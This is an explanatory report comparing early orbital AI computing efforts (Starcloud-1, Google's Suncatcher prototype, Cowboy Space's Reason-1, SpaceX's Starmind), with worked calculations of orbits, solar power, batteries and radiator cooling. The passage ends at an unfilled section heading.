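Reports differ on which Google model ran on Starcloud-1. NPR calls it a version of Gemini, Google's main commercial model, while Information Age and Data Center Frontier call it Gemma.

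Starcloud's own statement is weak support for NPR. The company says it was the first to run "a version of Gemini in space", but on the same page it quotes Hassabis congratulating it on the "First LLM contact from space using our highly efficient open source Gemma models!" Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, also named Gemma in a statement to CNBC quoted by AI News.

The model was Gemma. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, and two of its senior people said it was Gemma. A startup could also have used Gemma without special permission, while Google keeps Gemini's weights private. Starcloud's phrase "a version of Gemini" is imprecise but understandable, and probably reflects the fact that Google builds Gemma with the research behind Gemini.

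Google's Gemma had run in orbit on a competitor's chip before it ran there on a TPU, so Suncatcher was not the first satellite to return text from a Gemma model.

### Older AI in orbit

The European Space Agency put AI into space at least five years before Starcloud, which Information Age wrongly credits as the first company to do so. The agency's Φsat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, used AI to find pictures of the Earth spoiled by cloud, so that it didn't waste radio time sending them down. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Φsat-1 as an early example of processing data close to the camera that collected it.

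Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NASA had also put two general-purpose commercial computers, the Spaceborne Computer and its successor, on the International Space Station. In August 2024 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced that it was running a language model on the second one. This also casts doubt on Hassabis's phrase "first LLM contact from space", unless it refers only to satellites. Running a computer on a satellite is harder, because the station has far more power and cooling, and astronauts who can replace parts.

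Companies have continued to launch smaller AI computers. ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026) reports that STERNA, a unit from the Belgian startup EDGX, launched on 31 March 2026 on a small satellite that also carries other equipment. STERNA will run experiments in orbit.

Li and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Peking University have published some of the most useful results, from experiments with two satellites, BUPT-1 and BUPT-2. Readings from BUPT-1 showed that heat and available energy determined how much computing the satellite could do. Its processors' rated speed was a poor guide because the satellite couldn't always keep them running.

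On BUPT-2, the researchers tested SateLight, a system for updating software in orbit. It sends only the parts of a program that have changed, and the satellite combines them with the old copy to rebuild the new version. If the new version causes trouble, the satellite can return to the old one. Every update arrived correctly, and sending one took 57% less time on average and 91% less in the best case. At those rates, an upload that would have needed ten minutes of radio contact would take a little over four minutes on average and less than one at best, so it could fit into a single pass of eight or nine minutes.

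They also ran a model that answers questions about images, and heat sometimes interrupted it. Such a model keeps intermediate results in memory as it writes, and it has to repeat that work if the computer stops before the software saves them. Google's prototype has to stop after 15 to 20 minutes, so any long job would have the same problem.

Li and colleagues call a satellite that runs one model "AI-enabled", which describes the satellites behind both the haiku and Starcloud's greeting. They count such a system as infrastructure only when operators can update, monitor, schedule and recover the model, and coordinate it with other computers in space and on the ground. They say nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind.

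### Reason-1 and beaming power to the ground

The rocket that carried Google's prototype also carried Reason-1, the first satellite from Cowboy Space (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*). Cowboy, like Google, wants to build data centers in orbit, but Reason-1 has a different job, so it isn't competing to be the first to produce an AI response.

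Baiju Bhatt, who co-founded the stock-trading app Robinhood, started Cowboy Space in 2024 as Aetherflux, to collect solar power in space and send it to the ground. Evertiq's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to advance orbital data centers* (2026) reports that the company changed its name in May 2026, when it raised $275 million at a $2 billion valuation. Index Ventures led the round, and existing backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Breakthrough Energy Ventures joined it. In Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business*, Bhatt said the new name "captures the scale of ambition" in the company's new objectives.

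Reason-1 is part of Cowboy's original business. According to isstracker.pl's *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*, Cowboy developed it with the satellite manufacturer Apex to beam power to the ground using an infrared laser. The name is probably a tribute to Asimov's story *Reason*, which Google's researchers credit with the idea of collecting solar power in space.

Solar panels charge the satellite's batteries, which power a laser. The satellite keeps the beam on a receiver on the ground, where panels like solar cells turn the light back into electricity.

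Each step loses energy, and the distance makes the beam hard to aim. The US Naval Research Laboratory tested laser power beaming over about a meter and a half on the space station in 2023. *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days* (Hamisevicz, 2023) reported that the receiver produced about 1.5 watts, or around 11% of the energy put in. From 600 km up, Reason-1's beam would have to travel about 400,000 times as far.

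Even with perfect optics, a 30-centimeter telescope would spread infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer into a spot about 5 meters wide after 600 km. Holding that spot on a receiver as wide as the spot is like keeping a laser pointer on a small coin nearly 3 km away, from a vehicle moving at more than 7 km per second. Clouds would block most of the light.

Using the power in orbit is attractive because one kilowatt can run a TPU there without crossing the atmosphere. Suppose a one-kilowatt satellite like Google's beamed all its power down for an eight-minute pass and matched the laboratory's 11% efficiency. The receiver would collect about 15 watt-hours, roughly enough to charge a phone once.

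Star Catcher, another startup, wants to avoid the atmosphere in a different way, by building a power grid that sends energy between satellites. In September, Leong (2026) reported in *SpaceX To Launch Prototype Laser Grid For AI Data Centers In Space* that the company was preparing a test.

It is not known how much power Reason-1 generates or whether it carries an AI chip. It is also unclear whether Cowboy has contacted the satellite or beamed any power since launch. A successful test would be a notable result for power beaming, and precise aiming is also useful for sending data by laser, but the test would reveal little about running AI in orbit.

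### A rocket that becomes a data center

Cowboy's plans for AI begin with later vehicles. *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers* gives the company's schedule as a cluster of satellites in 2027 and its own rocket in 2028. Warfield (2026) reported in *Cowboy Raises $275M and Files for 20,000 Orbital Data Centers* that the company applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radios in the United States, three days after closing the funding round. Cowboy asked for permission to launch up to 20,000 satellites in a constellation called Stampede.

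Bhatt presented the rocket, Big Iron, in Palo Alto on 26 October, four days before Google announced its haiku. Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026) describes a stainless-steel vehicle 86 meters tall that can lift more than 15,000 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit. The lower stage returns to land. The upper stage, which most rockets discard after releasing their cargo, stays in orbit and unfolds into a satellite 132 meters long and 73 meters wide, larger than a soccer field. It would carry five racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and supply about one megawatt, a thousand times the maximum output of Google's prototype.

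Google makes its own chips and buys its satellite platform and launches from others, while Cowboy plans to make the rocket and satellite and buy the chips. Google would also spread its computer over many small satellites flying in close formation, but Cowboy would put its five racks on one structure, where ordinary cables can connect them.

A serious weakness of Cowboy's design is the number of launches it needs. Each data center uses up one rocket's upper stage, so 20,000 data centers need 20,000 launches. Nexithon Technologies argues that Cowboy would need all 20,000, plus a waiver from the FCC, to make computing in orbit cheaper than on the ground. At one launch a day, deploying them would take almost 55 years. If each satellite lasted five years, as Starcloud expects of its own, Cowboy would have to launch 4,000 replacements a year, or 11 a day, to keep the constellation at full size.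 SpaceX, the world's busiest launch company, flew its Falcon rockets fewer than 200 times in 2025.

The 2028 date is also hard to believe. Blue Origin, funded by Jeff Bezos, announced New Glenn in 2016 and first launched it in 2025. Cowboy is two years old and had not put anything in orbit before October. A small cluster of satellites launched by another company looks much more achievable, and would be fairer to compare with the pair of satellites Google plans for 2027.

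### SpaceX's plans for 2028

SpaceX is a more serious competitor, partly because the others depend on its rockets, which launched Starcloud-1, Reason-1 and Google's prototype. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called space the "only way to scale" data centers to meet future demand for AI, according to NPR. Musk has a financial interest in this view because SpaceX sells launches, and his claim is far more confident than anything Beals has said.

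SpaceX expects to begin deploying "orbital AI compute satellites" as early as 2028, according to a company filing cited by NPR. The satellites are called Starmind, and on 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer that will go inside them. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes it as a version of the Vera Rubin platform that Nvidia and SpaceX redesigned together for space. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it fits 72 graphics processors and 36 ordinary processors into a third of their usual space, and that SpaceX's Starship rocket will carry it up.

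One headline on Udinmwen's article gives 2027 as the launch date. The filing's date of 2028 is safer for regular deployment, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in one, though "as early as" means deployment could start later. Li and colleagues mention reports that SpaceX plans early demonstrations before a wider commercial service, so both dates could be right if a single test satellite flies in 2027.

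Starmind is close in size to the satellites Google plans for 2029. Each of Google's should match about one rack in an ordinary data center, and 72 processors is what Nvidia currently puts in one of its large racks. Projects this new rarely keep to their schedules, but if both companies do, SpaceX will have satellites of this kind in orbit about a year before Google.

SpaceX may also have a customer for its orbital data centers. The isstracker.pl report on Cowboy says that in May Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expressed interest in using them as part of a larger deal for computing on the ground. That is much weaker than an order, but it suggests that at least one large buyer takes the idea seriously.

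Nvidia can profit whichever of its customers succeeds. Wall (2026) notes in *The heart of Starmind* that other companies' AI satellites may also use Kyber Galaxy. NVIDIA (2026) also promotes its space products for analyzing pictures of the Earth more quickly. This kind of work, which Φsat-1 did in 2020, already has customers, whereas large data centers in orbit do not yet exist.

### Smaller competitors

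Aethero, a startup in San Francisco, planned to launch a computing satellite called Titan in fall 2026, but it is unknown whether it has launched. Titan's platform, from the Bulgarian company EnduroSat, has a peak power of 3.4 kilowatts, more than three times that of Google's prototype. isstracker.pl's *Aethero developing Titan satellite to advance space-based data center ambitions* gives Titan's target speed as more than 16,000 trillion operations a second, about 17 times the peak speed of one Trillium TPU. This comparison may overstate Titan's advantage, because chip companies often quote their highest speeds for less precise arithmetic.

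A company called Orbital was still arranging the design of its first satellite three weeks before Google's launch. Reflex Aerospace (2026), a German satellite manufacturer, announced on 10 September that it would lead the design of the platform for Orbital-1 and the constellation meant to follow.

### Three satellites side by side

Starcloud-1, Google's prototype and Reason-1 have all reached orbit. Reason-1 is in the table because its owner plans AI data centers, although the satellite's mission is to beam power.

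| Satellite | Launch date | Chip | Power | Model run | Published result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | 2 November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | Unknown | Gemma; a nanoGPT model, trained in orbit | Text replies and a completed training run; run times unknown | Starcloud-2, planned for October 2026; launch unconfirmed |
| Suncatcher prototype | 1 October 2026 | Four Google TPUs, probably Trillium | Up to 1 kW; one TPU at a time for 15 to 20 minutes | Gemma 4 | A haiku | Heat and radiation tests; two linked satellites in 2027 |
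| Reason-1 | 1 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Satellite cluster in 2027; Big Iron rocket in 2028 |

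## Powering chips from sunlight in orbit

The bulge around the Earth's equator keeps a dawn-dusk orbit facing the Sun all year without using any fuel.

### How the bulge turns an orbit

The Earth's radius is about 21 km larger at the equator than at the poles. The extra mass around the equator pulls a satellite slightly toward the equator whenever the satellite is north or south of it. This pull slowly swings the orbit's plane around the Earth's axis without changing the orbit's tilt, much as gravity makes the axis of a leaning, spinning top swing around in a circle instead of falling over. Engineers call this nodal precession.

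For a circular orbit, the plane turns at the rate

$$\dot{\Omega} = -\frac{3}{2}\,J_2\,n\left(\frac{R}{a}\right)^2\cos i$$

where J₂ is 0.00108, a measure of the bulge, n is the satellite's angular speed, R is the Earth's radius at the equator, a is the satellite's distance from the Earth's center, and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator.

To keep up with the Sun, the orbital plane must turn eastward 360° in 365.24 days, or 0.9856° a day. At 650 km, the altitude in Google's example, a satellite circles the Earth every 97.7 minutes, and everything in the formula except the cosine comes to 7.09° a day. The cosine of the inclination must therefore be −0.9856 ÷ 7.09, or −0.139, which gives an inclination of 98.0°.

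At inclinations below 90°, the orbital plane turns westward, which is the wrong way, and at exactly 90° it doesn't turn at all. At 98°, the satellite travels slightly against the Earth's rotation, and the plane turns eastward at the right speed. The Earth's equatorial bulge has less effect at higher altitudes, so higher orbits need a larger inclination.

### Why some shadow remains

The formula sets the orbit's tilt, but engineers can choose which way the orbital plane faces. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the plane faces the Sun's average position. The real Sun moves 23.4° north and south of the equator with the seasons, and the orbit leans 8° past the poles. Around one solstice these angles add up, so sunlight meets the plane at about 58.6° instead of 90°. A satellite at 650 km needs at least 65.2° to avoid the Earth's shadow completely, so it passes through the shadow on each orbit around that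 solstice.

It therefore has a shadow season of nearly three months, with a short night on every orbit. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculated how long these nights last at different altitudes:

| Altitude | Inclination | Days a year with shadow | Longest shadow per orbit | Total shadow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km | 97.6° | 97 | 21.7 minutes | 424 hours |
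| 650 km (Google's example) | 98.0° | 87 | 19.7 minutes | 338 hours |
| 800 km | 98.6° | 74 | 16.9 minutes | 234 hours |
| 1,000 km | 99.5° | 56 | 13.0 minutes | 130 hours |
| 1,400 km | 101.4° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 650 km, a satellite would be in sunlight for 96.2% of the year. The model agrees well with real missions. Hinode, a solar observatory at 680 km, has nights of up to 20 minutes from early May to early August, and the model predicts up to 19.2 minutes between 8 May and 4 August.

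*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes an orbit at about 1,600 km to avoid Earth's shadow altogether. That orbit takes more fuel to reach, exposes the chips to far more trapped protons, and would keep a dead satellite in space for centuries. Avoiding these problems with a lower orbit looks worthwhile, even though it gives up 4% of the sunlight.

### The cost in delay

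At noon, a user on the equator is out of range of satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, because a satellite at 650 km is above the horizon only within about 2,800 km of the point beneath it. The signal must travel at least 10,200 km each way through cables or other satellites, which takes about 68 milliseconds round trip even at the speed of light, compared with about 4 milliseconds for a user directly underneath.

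Six hours later, the Earth's rotation has carried the same user beneath the orbit, so the delay is longest around noon and midnight and shortest around six in the morning and evening. An extra 64 milliseconds hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. It matters more for games and live translation, which Wang and colleagues would assign to satellites passing closer to the user.

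### From sunlight to kilowatts

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1.361 kW per square meter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that solar cells convert 22% of it into electricity and cover 90% of the panel:

1.361 × 0.22 × 0.90 = 0.27 kW per square meter

Google's prototype generates at most one kilowatt, so it needs 3.7 square meters of panels, a little less than the area of a king-size bed. The researchers make the same calculation for the Starlink v2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. SpaceX hasn't published the size of its panels, but outside estimates, based partly on how bright the satellites look from the ground, put their total area at about 105 square meters per satellite. New panels of that size would generate 28 kW in full sunlight.

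Much of a panel's output never reaches the chips. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, sets out the losses that a designer has to include. His method can give a rough size for the satellites Google eventually wants, with dozens of TPUs each. Suppose one carries 48. Google doesn't publish the power draw of its Trillium chips, so the first two figures below are guesses:

- **TPUs:** at 300 watts each, 48 chips draw 14.4 kW.
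- **Host computers and networking:** another 100 watts per chip brings the total to 19.2 kW.
- **The rest of the satellite:** cooling, pointing and communications add 25%, the allowance in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which makes 24 kW.
- **Losses in the wiring and converters:** if 8% of the panels' output disappears on the way, they have to produce 26.1 kW.
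- **Aging:** if radiation and wear reduce the panels to 85% of their original output, they have to start at 30.7 kW.
- **Recharging:** in the middle of the shadow season, the panels have 78 minutes of sunlight per orbit to run everything and replace the energy used during the other 20. With batteries that return 90% of the energy put into them, this raises the requirement to 39.3 kW.

The 48-TPU satellite would need about 146 square meters of solar panels, 40% more than a Starlink v2 mini has. Counting only the TPUs' power gives 53 square meters, too low by a factor of almost three. Turyshev's own example, a one-megawatt data center, needs 5.6 square meters of panels for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. The 48-TPU satellite needs 7.6, probably in part because the 146-square-meter estimate sizes the panels for the worst day of the year.

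### Does a panel in orbit collect eight times as much?

Google's eightfold figure holds only in comparison with a panel at middle latitudes. Beals left out that condition in his 2025 summary of the research paper, which makes the claim sound more general than it is.

The paper cites a database of solar measurements but doesn't name a place or describe its weather. At 650 km, a panel that always faces the Sun receives about 11,500 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year. One-eighth of that is about 1,430, roughly what a panel lying flat in New York receives, given the city's cloudy days and short winter afternoons. The claim is therefore reasonable for a place with similar sunlight.

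Most of the advantage comes from more hours of sunlight. Sunlight in orbit is only 1.36 times as strong as the full midday sun on the ground, but the New York panel gets the equivalent of about 1,430 hours of full sun a year, while the panel in orbit gets more than 8,400.

Solar farms can be built in sunnier places than New York, however. In the Mojave Desert in California, a panel that turns to follow the Sun receives about 2,800 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, which cuts orbit's advantage from a factor of eight to about four.

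A data center also has to run at night, so the desert site needs about 14 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt it supplies around the clock. Charging losses raise orbit's advantage to about 4.4 to 1. The desert also gets only about half as much sun in December as in June, so comparing the worst month in each place raises the ratio to between 5 and 6 to 1.

The satellite needs only a third of a kilowatt-hour of storage for each kilowatt of power, because its longest night lasts 20 minutes. A solar plant in the desert needs more storage, but its batteries don't have to be launched into orbit. The ratio measures only sunlight, and an operator on the ground can make up for weaker sunlight by buying more panels.

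### Why a satellite in sunlight still needs batteries

NPR reported that the prototype's orbit "eliminates the need for carrying heavy batteries". But Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind said that the model ran on stored solar energy, according to Stanciuc. Google's claim about dawn-dusk orbits is weaker than NPR's, since Beals wrote only that nearly continuous power means "reducing the need for batteries".

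Part of the explanation is that the prototype probably isn't in a dawn-dusk orbit, so it passes through Earth's shadow on every circuit. Another reason to think so is that Google's satellite flew on a SpaceX Transporter mission, while SpaceX's shared launches to dawn-dusk orbit are called Twilight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Fire detectors, military tech demos, 3D printers among SpaceX rideshare payloads* (2026).

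But a battery is useful even in full sunlight. The light falling on a solar panel limits the current the panel can supply. If demand exceeds that limit, the voltage collapses and the computers shut down. A battery connected to the same supply line prevents this by supplying the extra current. When demand falls, the panels' spare output recharges the battery.

Suppose the prototype's panels are producing their full 1,000 watts, the satellite itself needs 300 watts, and a TPU with its host computer needs another 900. Together they need 200 watts more than the panels supply. Over a 20-minute run in sunlight, the battery would have to provide 67 watt-hours, about as much as a laptop's battery holds. With the chip off, the panels could replace that in just over six minutes. The same run in shadow would take 400 watt-hours from the battery, and recharging would take about 38 minutes of sunlight.

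Sanseviero's remark fits either case. In late October, the Sun barely rises or stays below the horizon all day in Svalbard, where the poem was received, but a satellite high overhead can still be in sunlight. If the chip generated the poem over Svalbard, the battery probably supplemented the panels' output. If it generated the poem earlier in the orbit, the battery may have supplied all the power.

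### Carry more batteries or pause the chips

The main question for the 48-TPU satellite is what to do during the shadow season. Running everything through a 19.7-minute night would take 7.9 kilowatt-hours. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes that a battery near the end of its life can supply 75 to 150 watt-hours per kilogram, so the satellite would need 53 to 105 kg of batteries. That is about 9 to 18% of the weight of a whole Starlink v2 mini, which is 575 kg.

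In an orbit with a 35-minute night on every circuit, the batteries would have to weigh 93 to 187 kg and would go through about 27,000 charging cycles in five years instead of 6,400. Batteries last for more cycles if they never drain far, so engineers might have to add still more capacity and leave much of it unused. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit still needs batteries, but they can be lighter and last longer.

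The operator could also pause the chips whenever the satellite is in shadow. This would reduce the year's computing by less than 4%, and the battery would need only about a fifth of the capacity, enough to keep the rest of the satellite running. Pausing would suit inference, because satellites elsewhere could answer the requests.

Passing through Earth's shadow would be more disruptive for training. A cluster 2 km across, moving at 7.5 km per second, enters the shadow in about a quarter of a second, so every satellite would have to stop computing almost at once. During the shadow season this would happen about 15 times a day, and the training job would have to save its progress each time.

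An operator with two clusters could avoid many of these interruptions. Cooper and Nikas found that satellites that cross the equator northward at dawn have their shadow season around the December solstice, while those that cross northward at dusk have it around the June solstice. Each season lasts about three months and the two don't overlap, so with a cluster in each orbit, one would always be in full sunlight. The operator could move a long training job between them twice a year.

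## Removing heat without air or water

Almost all the electricity that reaches a satellite's computers becomes heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. Turyshev treats the light from a satellite's communication lasers as negligible. The 48-TPU satellite in the earlier example draws about 26 kilowatts from its panels, so it has to shed about 26 kilowatts of heat while it runs.

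Computers are hard to cool in orbit, even though space is cold, because there is almost nothing around them to carry the heat away. On Earth, air molecules touch a warm computer, pick up some of its energy and move away, and a fan keeps bringing new ones. Water carries heat away better than air. A vacuum insulates so well that thermos flasks use one to keep coffee hot.

The heat can leave only as infrared radiation, which every warm object gives off. Radiation works in a vacuum, so Information Age is wrong to say that "heat doesn't radiate away" because there is no air. But at the temperatures chips can tolerate, radiation removes little heat from each square meter. Fins, which work on the ground by exposing more metal to the air, don't help much in space because closely spaced fins mostly radiate onto each other.

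### From the chip to the radiator

Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon told NPR that more computing means more heat in the confined space inside a satellite. The heat leaves in several steps, each of which needs a drop in temperature to keep it moving, so the chip is always hotter than the radiator.

The heat first crosses from the chip's package into a metal plate. Two metal surfaces that look flat touch at only a few high points, and in a vacuum the gaps between them conduct no heat. Engineers fill the gaps with a paste, a pad or a soft metal, called a thermal interface material. Repeated heating and cooling can slowly squeeze a paste out, which makes the chip run hotter even though everything else still works.

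A heat pipe can carry the heat away from the plate. It is a sealed tube with a porous lining, called a wick, and a little liquid, often ammonia on spacecraft. The liquid evaporates at the hot end, and the vapor flows to the cold end, where it condenses and releases its heat. The wick then draws the liquid back the way a paper towel soaks up a spill. Evaporation absorbs so much energy that a quarter of a gram of ammonia per second can carry 300 watts, without a pump or electricity.

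The other option is a pumped loop, which pushes liquid past the chips and out to the radiator. It can move more heat over longer distances, and flexible hoses can carry the liquid across the hinges of panels that unfold after launch. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive systems, which have no moving parts, because they are more reliable. Information Age reports that the prototype uses both heat pipes and pumped loops, while NPR mentions only pipes and radiators.

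A heat pipe dries out if the chip heats it faster than the wick can return liquid, and the hot end's temperature then jumps. Leaks can also disable the pipe, and so can corrosion if it produces gas that collects at the cold end. But these faults normally affect only one pipe, and a designer can add spares. In a pumped loop, a worn-out pump or a single puncture can stop the cooling for every chip on the loop. When a pump failed on the International Space Station in 2010, the station lost half of its external cooling. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump, and Google's satellites would have no crew to make such a repair.

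### How much heat a surface can emit

The heat a radiator loses is

$$P = \varepsilon\,\sigma A\,(T^4 - T_0^4)$$

where A is the emitting area, T is the radiator's temperature and T₀ is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε describes how well the surface emits compared with a perfect emitter, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

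Deep space is at about 3 K, so the T₀ term is negligible. At 300 K, or 27 °C, each square meter emits

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 watts

from each side that has a clear view of space.

Radiators also absorb heat from the Earth and the Sun, which reduces the net heat they shed. At 650 km the Earth fills much of the sky, and its infrared adds roughly 180 watts per square meter to a surface facing it, or about 50 to each side of a panel edge-on to the ground. White paint reflects about 80% of sunlight, but a white panel facing the Sun still absorbs some 270 watts per square meter, about two-thirds of what it emits at 300 K. Engineers therefore put radiators on the side that stays in shade, according to SpaceWar, a military space news site. A dawn-dusk orbit makes this easier because the Sun always shines on the satellite from the same side.

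Neighboring satellites can also block a radiator's view of space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention this problem for clusters packed more tightly than Google's 81-satellite example. In that example the effect should be small, because a satellite with 180 square meters of panels would cover less than 1% of the view from 100 meters away.

Information Age says that radiators can dissipate only about 300 watts per square meter. That is reasonable for a radiator near room temperature. It emits 413 watts per square meter, and subtracting the heat it absorbs from Earth leaves about 235 to 360. A hotter radiator emits more, so 300 watts isn't a physical limit.

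The same article says that TPUs can generate over 100,000 watts per square meter, more than 300 times as much. A 300-watt chip with a hot surface of 30 square centimeters, smaller than a playing card, would give off heat at that rate and would need a square meter of emitting surface. These figures can be used to work out how large a radiator a chip needs, and with a large enough one the chip could run without stopping. They are therefore not enough to support the conclusion Information Age draws from them, that the prototype has to pause every 15 minutes.

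### Sizing a radiator

A flat panel can emit from both sides, which halves the area an engineer has to launch. The table assumes an emissivity of 0.9 and a panel edge-on to the Sun and the ground, absorbing 50 watts per square meter on each side:

| Radiator temperature | Emitted per side (W/m²) | Net loss per side (W/m²) | Panel for 1 kW | Panel for the 48-TPU satellite (26 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
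| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 | 363 | 1.4 m² | 36 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 605 | 555 | 0.9 m² | 23 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 766 | 716 | 0.7 m² | 18 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 956 | 906 | 0.6 m² | 14 m² |

Even the coolest of these radiators is only a quarter as large as the 146 square meters of solar panels the same satellite needs. At a larger scale, Turyshev estimates that a megawatt of heat takes about 1,500 square meters of radiator at 350 K, before counting heat absorbed from outside, while his one-megawatt data center needs 5,600 square meters of solar panels.

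The 26-kilowatt figure assumes 300 watts per TPU, which is a guess, and newer chips draw far more. In *Introducing Brazos* (2026), Google engineers Padilla and Iyengar write that next-generation AI chips routinely exceed 1,000 watts. With 48 of those and the same allowances for everything else, the satellite would produce about 72 kilowatts of heat and need a panel of about 99 square meters at 300 K. Padilla and Iyengar say that ordinary air cooling can't cope with such chips even on the ground. Their system, Brazos, collects the heat in a closed loop of liquid and passes it to the air. A satellite could use a similar loop, but it would need a radiator to release the heat into space.

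### What running hotter saves and risks

A radiator at 350 K needs about half the area of one at 300 K to emit the same heat, because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature. But a hotter radiator also means hotter chips, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* lists the effects as shorter lifetimes, more leakage current and less timing margin.

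Leakage is current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off. It increases with temperature and produces more heat, which the radiator must also remove. Timing margin is the time left between a signal's arrival across part of the chip and the next clock tick. Signals generally slow down in a hot chip, and one that arrives late can produce a wrong result.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a radiator temperature of 370 K, citing a post in which Elon Musk said that graphics processors can operate at that temperature. It calculates that a satellite producing 40 kilowatts of heat would need 38 square meters of emitting surface, or a two-sided panel of 19 square meters. The calculation leaves out emissivity, absorbed heat and the temperature drop between chip and radiator. If the chips are at 370 K, the radiator has to be cooler. At 350 K,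 with the table's other assumptions, the same satellite needs 56 square meters, almost 50% more.

The temperature drop between chip and radiator can easily exceed 20 degrees. If it is a tenth of a degree per watt, a 300-watt chip runs 30 degrees hotter than the radiator, so a 350 K radiator would put the chip at 107 °C. That is undesirably hot for most processors and the memory packaged beside them. A 330 K radiator looks more realistic and would put the chip at 87 °C.

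### Why one chip runs for 15 to 20 minutes

*Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs* (Haslam, 2026) and NPR both report that heat limits the prototype's runs, while Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, attributes the limit to power. These accounts are compatible, because heat and power can both limit the same satellite.

Power is probably the reason only one chip runs at a time. At the guessed 300 watts each, four TPUs would draw 1,200 watts. That alone is more than the satellite can generate, and the host computer and radios need power too.

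Either limit could end a run. In the earlier example, the satellite itself uses 300 watts, and one TPU with its host computer uses another 900. If shadow and imperfect pointing reduce the panels' average output to 500 watts, 200 watts remain for computing, which over a 98-minute orbit is enough energy for a run of about 22 minutes. With an average of 650 watts, the run could last 38 minutes.

Heat could stop the TPU sooner. If the radiators can remove 500 watts and the satellite produces 1,200 during a run, the other 700 watts warm the satellite. After 20 minutes it would have stored 840 kilojoules, enough to warm 30 kg of aluminum by 31 °C. Once the TPU stops, the satellite would produce only 300 watts, so the radiators could remove the stored heat at 200 watts, which would take 70 minutes. The whole cycle would last 90 minutes, nearly one orbit.

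These inputs are illustrative, since Google hasn't published the real ones, but they show why a designer might accept the pauses. Radiators sized for the average heat load are less than half as large as radiators sized for the peak, and the satellite's metal stores the excess heat during peaks.

One run per orbit is therefore a plausible assumption, though none of the reports says how often the chips run. In Google's 650 km example, an orbit takes about 98 minutes:

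- A 15-minute run gives a duty cycle of 15 ÷ 98, or 15%.
- A 20-minute run gives 20 ÷ 98, or 20%.

That amounts to between 3.7 and 4.9 hours of computing a day. If the four chips share that time equally, each runs only 4% to 5% of the time. The prototype's altitude is uncertain, but the percentages barely change at the 800 km that Information Age reports, where an orbit takes about 101 minutes. Skipping every other orbit would halve the percentages.

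In reports published on or before launch day, NPR and Haslam described 15-minute runs, while Stanciuc gave a figure of 20 minutes a month later. Google may have lengthened the runs after seeing how warm the satellite became, or the reporters may have rounded differently.

Heat and energy also limited computing on the Chinese satellite BUPT-1. Li and colleagues want the software that assigns work to satellites to consider each satellite's temperature and battery charge, and to forecast both. At a given moment, two satellites with identical chips may be able to run for different lengths of time, which is rarely a concern with servers in the same air-conditioned building.

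Stanciuc reports that the two satellites planned for 2027 will generate more power. They will also need more radiator area, or heat will limit them even if power no longer does.

### Heating up and cooling down

A chip heats up when it runs and cools when it pauses, and these temperature changes strain its solder joints. As a rough rule, halving the temperature swing lets the solder last four times as many cycles.

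At one run per orbit, the prototype would complete about 5,400 runs in a year, or about 1,340 per chip. A future satellite at 650 km that paused its chips in the Earth's shadow to save batteries would pause them about 1,280 times a year. If the temperature swings are similar, the prototype could give Google a useful preview of how those pauses would wear the solder. Running the chips through the shadow would avoid that wear but require heavier batteries.

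During a pause, the radiator keeps losing heat and can get too cold. An aluminum panel weighing 5 kg per square meter, starting at 27 °C and receiving no heat from the chips, would cool to 0 °C in about three and a half minutes and to near −50 °C by the end of a 20-minute shadow. Water in its tubes could freeze and burst them, but ammonia stays liquid down to −78 °C. Designers can also add heaters, or valves that keep heat inside the satellite.

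*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* does use water for cooling, and relies on an orbit in constant sunlight to keep it from freezing. The water runs through an aluminum housing around the electronics, so the metal and water also shield the chips from radiation. This makes good use of the weight, but the water could freeze if the satellite entered shadow while the chips were stopped for long.

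The prototype is a weaker test of continuous cooling. In the example above, the satellite would need roughly an hour to reach a steady temperature, but the run ends after 20 minutes. The team can learn whether heat moves properly from the chip to the radiator, but a chip that stays cool for 20 minutes might still overheat in a satellite that runs all day.

### Are radiators too heavy?

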